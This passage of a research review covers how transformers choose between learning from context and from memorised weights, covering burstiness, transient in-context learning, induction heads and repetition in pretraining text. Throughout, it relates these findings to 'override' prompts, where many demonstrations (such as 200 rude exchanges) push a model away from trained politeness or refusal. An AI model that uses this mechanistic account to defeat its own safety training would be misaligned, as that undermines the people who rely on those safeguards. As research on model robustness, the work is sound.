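Reddy reproduced the main handwriting results in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each and a small classifier on top. Random points replace the pictures. An item of class $k$ is

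$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the class, $\eta$ is random noise and $\varepsilon$ sets how much members of a class differ. Each sequence contains eight labelled items and then a query.

Burstiness now has two settings. The first, $B$, is the number of times a class occurs in a sequence, so the context holds one item of the query's class at $B = 1$ and four at $B = 4$. The second, $p_B$, is the share of training sequences built this way. Raising any of $B$, the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning.

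The race explains all three effects. A higher $B$ puts more usable examples in each sequence, so the network finds the context solution sooner. More classes, or more varied ones, slow down memorising. For example, a hypothetical network that needs 5,000 steps to find the context solution and 20,000 to memorise 1,000 classes will end up relying on the context. With only 50 classes, it may finish memorising first and learn to ignore the context, even if the data is just as bursty. With a Zipf exponent of 1, the network memorises the few common classes early, while the many rare ones keep producing errors that only the context solution can fix.

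Whenever $p_B$ was below 1, Reddy's networks ended up with the in-weights solution, because some sequences then contained no clue to the answer and copying could not bring the loss to zero. In the handwriting experiments, by contrast, Chan and colleagues' models still relied on the context when 90% of sequences were bursty, possibly because they had not trained long enough to finish memorising.

Other work supports the idea of a race. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports experiments on a related task in which a higher $B$ tended to make networks skip an early phase of memorising pairs. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) gives one reason why burstiness speeds up learning from context, because an untrained attention layer already gives the relevant token $B$ times the weight if it appears $B$ times. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*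 (2024) also emphasises learning speeds. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) derive the dependence on data mathematically for a broad class of synthetic tasks.

### Longer training can undo the effect

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context accuracy rose, peaked and then slowly fell, while the training loss kept improving. The context always contained the answer, so the decline cannot be due to the shortage of clues that determined the outcome of Reddy's runs.

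They suggest that copying from the context always stays slightly inexact because attention gives a little weight to examples that do not match. A memorised label avoids this error, so a model can keep reducing its loss by relying on memory instead. Burstiness still helped, and comparing their results with the earlier ones, they note that more of it gives in-context learning a higher peak and a slower decline.

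Other properties also affected how in-context learning rose and faded, though adding layers made no consistent difference. With the total fixed at 256,000 character-label pairs, 12,800 characters with 20 examples each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 each. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, and an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues (2023) replaced the pictures with token representations from LLaMA, a family of language models, in-context learning faded sooner.

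L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, was the most reliable way to preserve in-context learning, which then lasted throughout training. The models memorised little or nothing under this penalty. Penalising only the feed-forward layers, where earlier research locates much stored information, or only the image encoder also slowed the decline, but penalising only the attention layers did not. This pattern fits a competition in which memorising displaces copying.

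The fading also occurs with data other than handwriting. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning* studies it in sequences drawn from a mixture of Markov chains. Panwar and colleagues (2023), in *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*, describe a similar "forgetting" in models that learn mathematical functions. However, Reddy's small networks never showed the fading. Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise a finite training set.

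If the same decline happened in language models, longer pretraining could make their trained behaviour harder to override. Singh and colleagues (2023) point out that language has a huge number of rare items and a moderate skew, and that both postpone the decline. They offer this as a reason nobody had documented it in large language models.

### Strategy coopetition

If models end up relying on memory, it is odd that they learn from context at all. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the reason inside a transformer small enough to analyse part by part. It had two attention layers, and each sequence held two labelled characters and a query.

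Their "Flip" test sets up a cleaner conflict between context and training than the relabelling test above. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and character Y always had 25. The context now pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the query is X. A model that follows the context answers 25, and one that follows its training answers 24. Both labels appear in the context, so the model can give either. Early in training, one demonstration per character was usually enough to override the trained label. Later the model gave the two answers about equally often, and by the end it almost always gave the trained label.

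The model had memorised which label belongs to which character, but it could use these pairings only to pick a label out of the context. It scored 98.7% when the correct label was in the context but attached to the wrong character, and barely above chance when neither label in the context was correct for the query. Singh and colleagues (2025) call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

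Both strategies run through the same two layers:

1. In the in-context strategy, the first layer attaches to each label some information about the character just before it.
2. The second layer compares the query with this information, finds the label whose character matches, and copies that label to the output.
3. In the hybrid strategy, the first layer stops looking at the previous character, and each label keeps only information about itself.
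4. The second layer still compares the query with the labels and copies the best match, but the match now depends on associations learned in training.

So the first layer's function changes, while the second layer hardly changes. To check this, the second layer from the end of training was put into earlier versions of the model. Versions from after the initial learning phase behaved as they had before the swap. Freezing the first layer at any point in training kept the mix of strategies as it was at that point.

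The hybrid strategy can help in-context learning emerge because both use the same second layer. Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a new model on data with labels reshuffled in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, and its learning plateaued for a long time. The model learned quickly when its second layer was copied from a finished model. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily in data that also allowed the hybrid strategy. A second layer from a model trained only on the hybrid strategy also worked if it was taken midway through that training, between about 10 and 32 million sequences. Once the hybrid strategy was fully formed, further training on bursty data produced no in-context learning.

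They condense this into a small mathematical model with four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of which has a correct value marked with a star:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu_1\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so each strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. The in-context strategy needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the hybrid needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared $b$ and $c$ represent the second layer. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at once, because they compete for the first layer. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has only 20, so $a$ is quicker to learn and rises first. But if $\mu_1$ is above zero, the in-context strategy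 can never bring the loss all the way down, and $a$ falls back to zero as $d$ is learned.

Setting $\mu_1$ to zero should then keep the faster strategy ahead. In the handwriting task, the handicap arises because the context shows a different drawing of the query's character. When Singh and colleagues (2025) put the identical drawing in the context, in-context learning persisted in both the two-layer model and the 12-layer model from 2023.

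### Exact copies, in pictures and brain signals

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, found that bursty training sequences produced no in-context learning on photographs of objects and textures (the CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and DTD collections). In-context learning did emerge when they replaced the related pictures in the context with exact copies of the query picture. On Omniglot, where bursty sequences already worked, copies made the effect stronger and steadier.

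Copying a label from the context takes two skills, matching the query to an earlier item and identifying that item's label. Neither skill lowers the loss without the other. An exact copy of the query in the context makes matching trivial, so the network can learn the second skill.

Bratulić and colleagues found that a single copy per sequence was enough for models to learn from context, and they conclude that burstiness is not essential. That holds only if burstiness means several repeats in one sequence. The query's class appeared in 90% of their training sequences, compared with about 0.5% for eight random draws from 1,600 classes, which is extreme clustering by the usual definition. They showed that one copy can be as effective as three looser repeats.

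Difficulty mattered here too. Randomly changing the query's label in 20% of sequences, with the same change applied throughout each bursty sequence, made memorising less useful and brought out in-context learning with as few as 200 characters. The hardest task was classifying recordings of the brain's electrical activity into three classes. On the most favourable of three new datasets, bursty training alone gave 33.8% accuracy, about chance. Adding changed labels raised it to 38.8%, and adding exact copies as well raised it to 47.7%. Accuracy on the other two datasets reached only 37.6% and 39.7%.

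Text naturally contains exact copies, because a repeated word is usually the same token each time. Bratulić and colleagues counted repeated strings in Wikipedia and two collections of web text and found many repeats within windows of 2,048 tokens, even for strings 20 tokens long. This repetition may be why in-context learning seems more durable in language models than in models trained on drawings.

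### Rare tasks and heavy tails

Azizian and Hasan study the other property of language that the handwriting experiments picked out, its long tail of rare cases. They treat each training sequence as the product of a hidden task $\theta$, such as the slopes of a line that the model must infer from points. The pretraining distribution $\pi(\theta)$ gives the density of each task. For an ideal predictor that has seen $T$ observations from a true task $\theta^*$, they bound the average error in identifying the task by

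$$\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right),$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, fixes how they measure the error. Tasks that were rare in pretraining need more observations, and a heavy tail makes unusual tasks less rare. At six standard deviations from the centre, $\log 1/\pi$ is about 18.9 for a normal distribution but only 7.7 for a heavy-tailed Student distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. At one and a half standard deviations the order reverses, with 2.0 for the normal and 2.8 for the Student.

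Transformers trained on linear regression with heavy-tailed pretraining did better on tasks far from the centre of the task distribution and worse on tasks close to it. The benefit on distant tasks disappeared when there were few training tasks. This is consistent with a bound that Azizian and Hasan also prove, in which heavier tails require more training tasks for reliable performance on new ones.

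The "tail" here concerns which tasks occur overall, so the result is closer to the Zipf experiments than to burstiness. Stronger dependence between the observations in a sequence also raised the number of training tasks needed. In a numerical process with long memory, cutting the training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, while with a shorter memory the error barely changed. Clustered words are one kind of dependence, so burstiness could have a drawback as well as a benefit, though nobody tested repeated items here.

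### How general is the trade-off?

A single network can learn both abilities. Reddy added sequences with new classes to the training data, so that neither strategy could handle every sequence, and the network learned both. Skewed data had the same result in the handwriting experiments. The sharp trade-off appeared when either strategy could solve the whole task alone, so it reflects the experimenters' choice of task. Model width also matters somewhat, since Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning declined more slowly in wider models.

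Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, replace the single trade-off with a separate choice for each input. (The first author is Bryan Chan; Stephanie Chan led the 2022 work.) Their simplified model combines a predictor $g$ that uses memory with a predictor $h$ that copies labels from the context:

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\,g(x) + \bigl(1-\alpha(\tilde{x})\bigr)\,h(\tilde{x}).$$

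Here $x$ is the query, $\tilde{x}$ is the query together with its context, and $\alpha$ moves towards whichever predictor has the lower error on that input. The avoidable error of $g$ is roughly inversely proportional to the number of times the query has appeared in training. The error of $h$ cannot fall below a certain level when the context includes irrelevant examples. A model should therefore use the context for rare items and switch to memory for each item as it appears more often in training.

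To test this, Bryan Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on five common and five rare classes, then shifted the labels so that the memorised answers were wrong and the answers given in context were right. With more training data, the models stopped following the context, first for the common classes and later for the rare ones. When the inputs were so noisy that memorising never became reliable, the models followed the context throughout. They conclude that how easily a model can learn the data matters more than the distribution itself. Burstiness is then one influence among several, and a model could be easier to override on subjects it rarely saw in training than on those it saw constantly.

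When a model has both abilities, the two still conflict in an override, because the model has to give either a rude reply or a polite one. Which reply it gives depends more on the relative strength of the two strategies on that input than on whether the model has both.

### From characters to language models

Bryan Chan and colleagues also tested what happens when a prompt contradicts a memorised fact, using Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained it further on eight questions about where people live, half with real names and cities and half with invented ones. They then gave it prompts that placed the person in a different, imaginary city. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt. The retrained model sometimes gave the memorised city instead, and even when it did not, the memorised city had become more probable. The test is small, and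 it varies the strength of a memory without changing the burstiness of the pretraining data. But it shows that strengthening a language model's memory of a fact can make the context less effective.

The Gemini experiment also matches the order of events in an override. An assistant can already learn from its context when post-training teaches it to be polite or to refuse. In the handwriting experiments, a model learns its labels and its ability to use the context in the same training run, so the finding that a fully learned memory strategy prevents in-context learning from ever emerging has no direct counterpart in an override.

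The handwriting models were also trained to predict only the query's label, while a language model is trained to predict every token. In the standard handwriting sequences, a repeated character always keeps its label, so copying that label is always right. Repetition in prose is a less reliable guide to what comes next, so burstiness could have a much weaker effect on a language model than on the handwriting models.

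The conflict tests are also very short. The Flip test includes one relabelled example of each character, and the 2022 relabelling test includes four. These tests can show which strategy is stronger at that length, but an override prompt may contain hundreds of demonstrations, and a model that still uses its trained labels after one example may switch to the labels in the prompt after fifty.

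## How repeated word pairs build copying circuits

In ordinary text, the closest equivalent to a character and its label is a word and the word that follows it, such as "Virginia" and "Woolf". Induction heads are the part of a language model that copies such pairs from earlier in the context. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that these heads account for much of what language models learn from their prompts. The heads appear during a short stretch of early training, when the loss also drops sharply and the models get better at using their context.

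### Copying in two layers

Take the string "Virginia Woolf met Leonard and Virginia", with each word as one token. A transformer with induction heads can predict "Woolf" as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and adds that token's identity to the numbers stored at the position. The position of "Woolf" now holds two facts: its own token is "Woolf", and the token before it was "Virginia".
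2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Virginia", with the "token before" entry at every earlier position. The match is at "Woolf", so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The head copies the token at that position to the output, which raises the predicted probability of "Woolf".

The circuit doesn't depend on anything the model has stored about Woolf, so it would also complete an invented pair such as "dax torm". The later layer's comparison relies on what the early layer wrote, so a single-layer transformer can't do it unless it is enormously wide. The handwriting models used the same arrangement to learn from their context, with a label in place of the next word.

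Large models have many induction heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained transformers on synthetic data and found that the heads differ and that their effects add up. They also traced the data's effect on when the heads form to smaller parts of the circuit, all of which must form before the circuit can work.

### A score for detecting the circuit

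To find induction heads, researchers give the model a list of random tokens followed by the same list again. Random tokens make the weights useless as a guide, so only the context can help. For a list of $s$ tokens, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the prefix-matching score of a head as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1},$$

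where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the share of attention that the head gives, from token $i$ of the second copy, to token $i+1$ of the first. Suppose the input is "lamp river seven blue lamp river seven". At the second "lamp", a perfect induction head would put all its attention on the first "river", at the second "river" on the first "seven", and at the second "seven" on "blue". If the actual shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8.

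The best heads of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978 in the version of the test used by *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), where a random head would score about 0.011.

A high score measures where a head attends, not how much the model relies on it. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the single best head clearly hurt copying in three models from the OPT and Pythia families but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did about as much damage as removing the head, or more.

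### How much repetition is enough

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models on 1 billion tokens of CC100 web text and tracked the best prefix-matching score in each. Most of the models had two layers of eight heads and 50 million parameters. The score stayed flat at first, then climbed abruptly and levelled off. The number of weight updates before the climb, $U$, depended on the batch size $B$ (how many sequences the model processes per update) and the context length $C$:

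$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the climb should begin after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it should begin after 390 updates, but those contain about 820 million tokens. Model size made no difference in the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

Longer contexts also contain more repeated word pairs, so this result does not isolate the effect of repetition. Aoyama and colleagues therefore fixed the batch size and context length, and selected chunks of natural text to vary the share with at least one repeated pair. When more chunks had repeats, the score climbed more steeply and ended higher. When only 30% of chunks had repeats, no heads formed.

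Repetition had no statistically significant effect on when the climb started. However, only a handful of models were tested, and the correlation between repetition and starting point was −0.64 ($p = 0.12$), which suggests that heads may form earlier with more repetition. A moderate effect on timing is still possible.

Counting the chunks that contain repeats doesn't distinguish a chunk with one repeated pair from a chunk with ten. For finer control, Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they could set repetition frequency (how often a token recurs) and reliability (how often the recurrence is followed by the same token as before). Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000, and they sampled neighbouring tokens using the word-pair statistics of CC100. No token recurred in the first half of a sequence, and the second half had the chosen frequency and reliability. They trained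 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

A simple formula predicts the best score in each model from the frequency $f$ and the reliability $r$:

$$\text{score} \approx \sigma\bigl(4.299\,(0.472\ln f + 1.251\ln r + 2.322)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The predicted score is 0.5 along the curve

$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378},$$

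which Aoyama and colleagues treat as the boundary for the formation of induction heads. If half of all tokens are repeats, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.20. If one token in ten is a repeat, it is at 0.37, and if one in a hundred is, it is at 0.89. Rare repeats can still produce a head, but only if they are almost perfectly predictable.

### Why reliability matters more than frequency

Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1. Both settings produce three repeated pairs per hundred tokens, but copying fails more often in the second. At a frequency of 0.1, ten tokens in a hundred are repeats, and copying gives the right next token after three of them and the wrong one after seven. At a frequency of 0.3, thirty tokens in a hundred are repeats, and copying is right after three and wrong after 27.

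A rough calculation shows how much reliability affects the training loss. Suppose that, without copying, a model gives the token that followed last time a probability of 5%. Copying can raise this at most to the true rate at which that token follows again. Going from 5% to 30% lowers the average NLL by 0.32 per repeat, while going from 5% to 10% lowers it by only 0.02. Even with three times as many repeats, the total saving at a true rate of 10% is about a fifth of the saving at 30%, so training would favour the circuit much less strongly.

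The fitted formula gives these two settings scores of 0.24 and 0.008. The first is below the boundary, but Aoyama and colleagues count it as a case where heads form, so the boundary is better read as the point where a head becomes strong than where it first appears. A score of 0.24 is still well above chance, because in their simulations random attention would rarely exceed 0.16 even in a context of only 16 tokens.

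Near the boundary, other properties of the text decided whether induction heads formed. Aoyama and colleagues also generated fully artificial languages, some with Zipf-like word frequencies and some with words that fell into categories. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the heads formed only in models trained on the language with both properties. When both values were 0.9, they formed without either property. But even at those values, prefix-matching scores were not high for languages in which the current token gave no information about the next, although other measures detected some copying.

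### How memory and repetition change the training signal

The grid shows how much repetition produced a head, but not how repetition acts during training. Musat and colleagues derive that effect mathematically for a simplified transformer. Their results concern the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights. A circuit develops more slowly when its gradient is smaller.

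The example model has two layers with one attention head each, and learns to complete pairs such as "a b" from a list of pairs in its context. Although it has about 50,000 weights, it did nearly all of its learning along four directions in weight space. Three of these correspond to attending to the previous token, matching the current token and copying the result. The fourth stores memorised associations.

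To check this, Musat and colleagues erased everything except the three copying directions. The model still completed unfamiliar pairs with 0.75 accuracy, compared with 0.77 before. Removing any one of the three directions reduced that accuracy to 0.05 or less. With only the memory direction left, the model scored 0.99 on familiar pairs that were not in the context and 0.01 on unfamiliar pairs.

The first result concerns a model that has already memorised the usual associations. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries that involve a rare token, which the model cannot have memorised. Among the other queries, let $f_v$ be the share in which a familiar token has an unusual successor in this particular document. Their example is "Alan", usually followed by "Turing" in computer science books but sometimes by "Baker". The gradient of the copying circuit is then multiplied by

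$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v.$$

Copying can still reduce the loss when memorisation gives no prediction, as with a rare token, or the wrong one, as with "Alan Baker". When "Turing" does follow "Alan", memorisation already gives the right prediction and leaves almost no error for the copying circuit to learn from. If $f_r = 0.2$ and $f_v = 0.1$, the factor is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$, so the circuit receives 28% of the training signal it would get without memorisation. If familiar tokens had unusual successors half the time ($f_v = 0.5$), it would receive 60%. The formula describes the competition between memorising and copying in Reddy's experiments.

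The second result concerns burstiness. Let $b$ be the number of times that the relevant pair occurs among the $n$ pairs in the context. Then

$$\text{gradient at } b = b \times \text{gradient at } 1 \times \bigl(1 + O(b/n)\bigr).$$

Each copy of the relevant pair pushes the circuit in the same direction, while the pushes from unrelated pairs average out to zero. Four copies among 100 pairs therefore make the signal about four times as strong, to within a few per cent. That would roughly make up for the memory in the example above, since $4 \times 0.28 = 1.12$.

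The correction is small only when unrelated pairs greatly outnumber the relevant one. They did not in the handwriting experiments, where the query's character made up three of the eight examples in a bursty sequence.

Several other assumptions separate the mathematics from a real language model:

- Each common token has exactly one usual partner, and all such pairs are interchangeable.
- The pairs sit at random distances from one another.
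- Rare tokens get new numerical representations in every sequence, so the model can never memorise them.
- Different tokens and positions have representations that do not overlap.
- Training adjusts where each head attends but not what it writes, which goes into a separate space for each head.

The result about memory also requires a very large vocabulary, fully learned associations and a context without the usual partner. An article about Alan Baker that also mentions Turing would not meet the last condition. The core analysis leaves out feed-forward layers, although Musat and colleagues argue it extends to them.

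Both results concern how strongly training pushes the model to form the copying circuit at a given moment. A stronger push should make the circuit form sooner, but it does not determine whether a fully trained model copies more.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured the effect on speed. In their simplest task, only one item in a sequence of $T$ matters. An untrained attention layer spreads its weight evenly, so the relevant item gets a share of only $1/T$ and the loss hardly falls. The rest of the network slowly learns how to use the item, which gives attention a reason to focus on it, and the added focus speeds up the rest. They derive that the initial plateau should last for a time roughly proportional to

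$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{B},$$

where $d$ is the number of values that describe each item and $B$ is now the number of times the relevant item appears. Simulations of the simple model matched this almost exactly. In a standard two-layer transformer the plateau shrank as $B^{-0.80}$, so four appearances would cut it to about a third instead of a quarter.

When transformers were trained to recall pairs, a task that calls for an induction head, repetition within the context made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, even on test sequences without repeats. Showing a few items more often across the whole training set, which changes their frequency rather than their burstiness, made it emerge up to twice as soon.

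Very heavy repetition was counterproductive. When the query appears several times in its context, a model can often succeed by giving the most frequent value in the sequence, but this shortcut fails once the repeats are gone. Zucchet and colleagues also conclude that varied data works better in the long run, so faster early learning from repetition need not produce a better model.

### Does ordinary text already contain enough repetition?

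All of this supports the idea that repetition helps build copying circuits, but a burstier corpus would not necessarily make a fully trained model copy more. If ordinary text already lies far beyond the boundary, every language model will develop strong induction heads, and extra burstiness may only change when they form or how strong they are. This saturation objection applies only to the stronger claim about override, that differences in burstiness between corpora make some models easier to override than others.

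Aoyama and colleagues measured repetition in four English corpora. The table gives their figures for sequences of 1,024 tokens with the GPT-2 tokeniser, and compares them with the fitted formula.

| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the boundary | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
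| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| CC100 (web pages) | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The Pile is well past the boundary, so by this formula more repetition could barely raise its score. Dolma and FineWeb are past it by a smaller margin, and CC100 does not reach it.

Yet models trained on CC100 do form induction heads, even with contexts of 64 tokens, where the corpus's reliability is only 0.07. The formula evidently does not apply directly to natural text. One likely reason is that the artificial text had the same reliability for every token. In real prose, "Virginia" may be followed by "Woolf" nearly every time while "the" is followed by something new, so an average of 0.14 can include many repeats that are almost certain. A head could form from these repeats alone. The artificial sequences also had repeats only in their second half, whereas the corpus figures cover whole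 sequences. CC100 therefore gives the objection some support that the table does not show, because if its text is repetitive enough to produce heads, most pretraining corpora probably are too.

Timing is the easiest part of the objection to settle. Zucchet and colleagues found large speed-ups in a recall task, as the mathematics of Musat and colleagues predicts, but Aoyama and colleagues found no clear change in natural text. Even a fourfold difference in timing would matter little by the end of training. Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the formation of heads at around a billion tokens in large training runs, and current models train on trillions.

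The evidence on how repetition affects the strength of copying circuits is less consistent. More repetition raised the final scores of models trained on CC100, but models trained on the artificial text already scored high across a wide region past the boundary. At the most extreme setting (frequency and reliability both 0.9), the best head attended almost perfectly but contributed less to the output than the best heads in models trained on some less repetitive texts.

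It is also unclear whether a stronger head makes a model better at using its context. Across the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, those with higher prefix-matching scores tended to gain more from context, but the correlation of 0.57 was not statistically significant, and all eight scores were close to the maximum.

### What happens when copying practice is added or removed

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added repetition to training data to test its effect on behaviour. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile and inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet came before about half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other versions used reversed copies or a mixture of forward and reversed copies. Models of the same size were trained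 with the same amount of computation, so the snippets displaced some natural text.

In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. Few-shot scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. At 0.5 billion parameters, for example, the average was 23.9 with forward copies and 23.6 without. At 1 billion, the model trained only on natural text had more active induction heads (12 against 6) and did clearly better on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

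Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction head in every layer and repeated the simple tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the score fell by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 14.5% in the model trained with forward copies. The smaller models showed the same pattern. Training with forward copies apparently produced spare heads that the models did not depend on much. These percentages are noisy, though, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%.

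This is the closest existing test of the saturation objection, and it supports it. But random snippets poorly represent bursty prose, in which repeated words also convey the topic. The snippets also took the place of some natural text in training, and predictions on ordinary text were worse at every model size. A burstier natural corpus would have neither drawback, so it might affect behaviour in ways these snippets did not. However, a repetitive natural corpus may also contain duplicated documents, which can be harmful in themselves.

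Şahin and colleagues did the reverse by removing the reward for copying. They trained two models of 1 billion parameters on the same text from the Pile. For one of them, the training loss ignored every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair, which was 31.7% of the total. This model ended up with fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random lists was 66% below the ordinary model's. The reduced training signal alone does not explain the difference, because a third model, whose loss ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, repeated lists with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps. At that point, the ordinary model's accuracy was 93.7%, and that of the model with no reward for copying was 13.3%.

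The model with weak copying could still learn tasks from demonstrations. Şahin and colleagues used 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of copying it from the question, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. With five demonstrations, the model with weak copying averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When none of the demonstrations contained the correct answer, the model with weak copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Part of the ordinary model's earlier score had come from repeating answers it had just seen. The model with weak copying still developed heads that represent a whole task rather than a repeated word.

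These results also weaken the older argument that induction heads underlie learning from demonstrations. Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean more than learning from demonstrations. A common measure of this broader ability is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Şahin and colleagues found that the sudden improvement in this measure during training comes mainly from copying. When they counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared, and the two models improved by similar amounts.

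The experiment does not show that burstiness is unimportant. Both models read the same clustered text, and the one with weak copying could still use a recent "harpoon" to predict "whale" or "ship". It lost only the reward for predicting the second half of a repeated pair. A model may therefore learn from clustered topics to use its context in ways that don't involve induction heads and that the prefix-matching score would not measure.

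None of these behavioural tests used a context that conflicted with what the models had learned in training, so stronger copying could still matter in an override even if it made no difference on the tests. The models also had context windows of only 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, too short for an override prompt with hundreds of exchanges.

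## Repeated words and repeated behaviours

Şahin and colleagues' model with weak copying could still learn tasks from demonstrations, which suggests that natural text teaches this ability through some other kind of repetition. Suppose a newspaper's gardening columnist insults every reader who writes in, and this week's letters are mostly about slugs. Four things recur in the column, and each helps a language model predict the rest of it.

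| What recurs | Example | What a model gains by expecting it to continue |
|---|---|---|
| A token | "slugs" appears in most of the letters | It can give "slugs" a higher probability throughout the column |
| A word pair | "tape" nearly always follows "copper" | It can predict "tape" confidently after each "copper" |
| A format or task pattern | Each letter ends with a name and a town, and then advice follows | It can predict where the next answer starts and that it will contain advice |
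| A speaker's stance or character | The columnist insults every reader | It can expect an insulting answer to a letter about roses, even if the insult is new |

One kind of recurrence can occur without the others. A kinder columnist writing about slugs would still repeat words and format. A rude columnist who changed subject with every letter would repeat few words but keep the same stance.

Like the second columnist's work, the 200 rude exchanges in the politeness example repeat a behaviour. They also share a question-and-answer format, but so would 200 polite exchanges, so only the rudeness distinguishes this prompt from one that would leave the model polite. Burstiness measures mostly count tokens, and reliability counts word pairs, so both may miss repeated behaviour, which matters most for override.

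### Parallel structures in pretraining text

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether repeated patterns in ordinary text teach models to use demonstrations. They define a parallel structure as two phrases in the same context window that follow the same distribution, or loosely the same template. In one passage, "We will estimate" and "it can be" both consist of a subject, a modal verb and a main verb. Other pairs, such as the names of two basketball players, each followed by the player's position, need some knowledge of the world.

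To find these pairs automatically, Chen and colleagues assumed that practice on one example of a task helps with another. They took a small GPT-2 model (an early OpenAI language model) with weights $w$ and trained it for one step on the earlier phrase, which gave new weights $w_f$. They then measured how much this raised the probability of $x_l$, the last token of the later phrase, given the words before it, $c_l$:

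$$\alpha = \log \frac{p_{w_f}(x_l \mid c_l)}{p_{w}(x_l \mid c_l)}.$$

The subscript of $p$ shows which weights the model used. If the step raised the probability of "2013" from 2% to 3%, $\alpha$ would be 0.41. To save computation, the model was trained on earlier phrases in batches of 128, so a high score shows that some part of the earlier text helped, but not which phrase.

They replaced the last token of the highest-scoring later phrases with a random token, then continued pretraining four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion parameters) on the altered text. They then tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as turning "fly" into "flew", with 64 to 128 demonstrations. The table gives the results for the 345-million-parameter model, in percentage points above chance.

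| What the random tokens replaced | Average of nine tasks | Copying task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.8 | 29.6 |
| Tokens chosen at random | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Other words that depend on distant text | 28.1 | 3.9 |
| Parallel structures, except repeated word pairs | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| All parallel structures | 16.7 | 0.9 |

Across the four models, replacing parallel structures lowered accuracy by 51.1% on average, while replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it by 1.5%. Accuracy still fell by 37.9% when Chen and colleagues did not replace phrases that ended in the same two words. Even performance on the copying task fell sharply in that version, although the text still contained every repeated pair. Models therefore seem to learn to follow demonstrations from many kinds of pattern, not only literal repetition.

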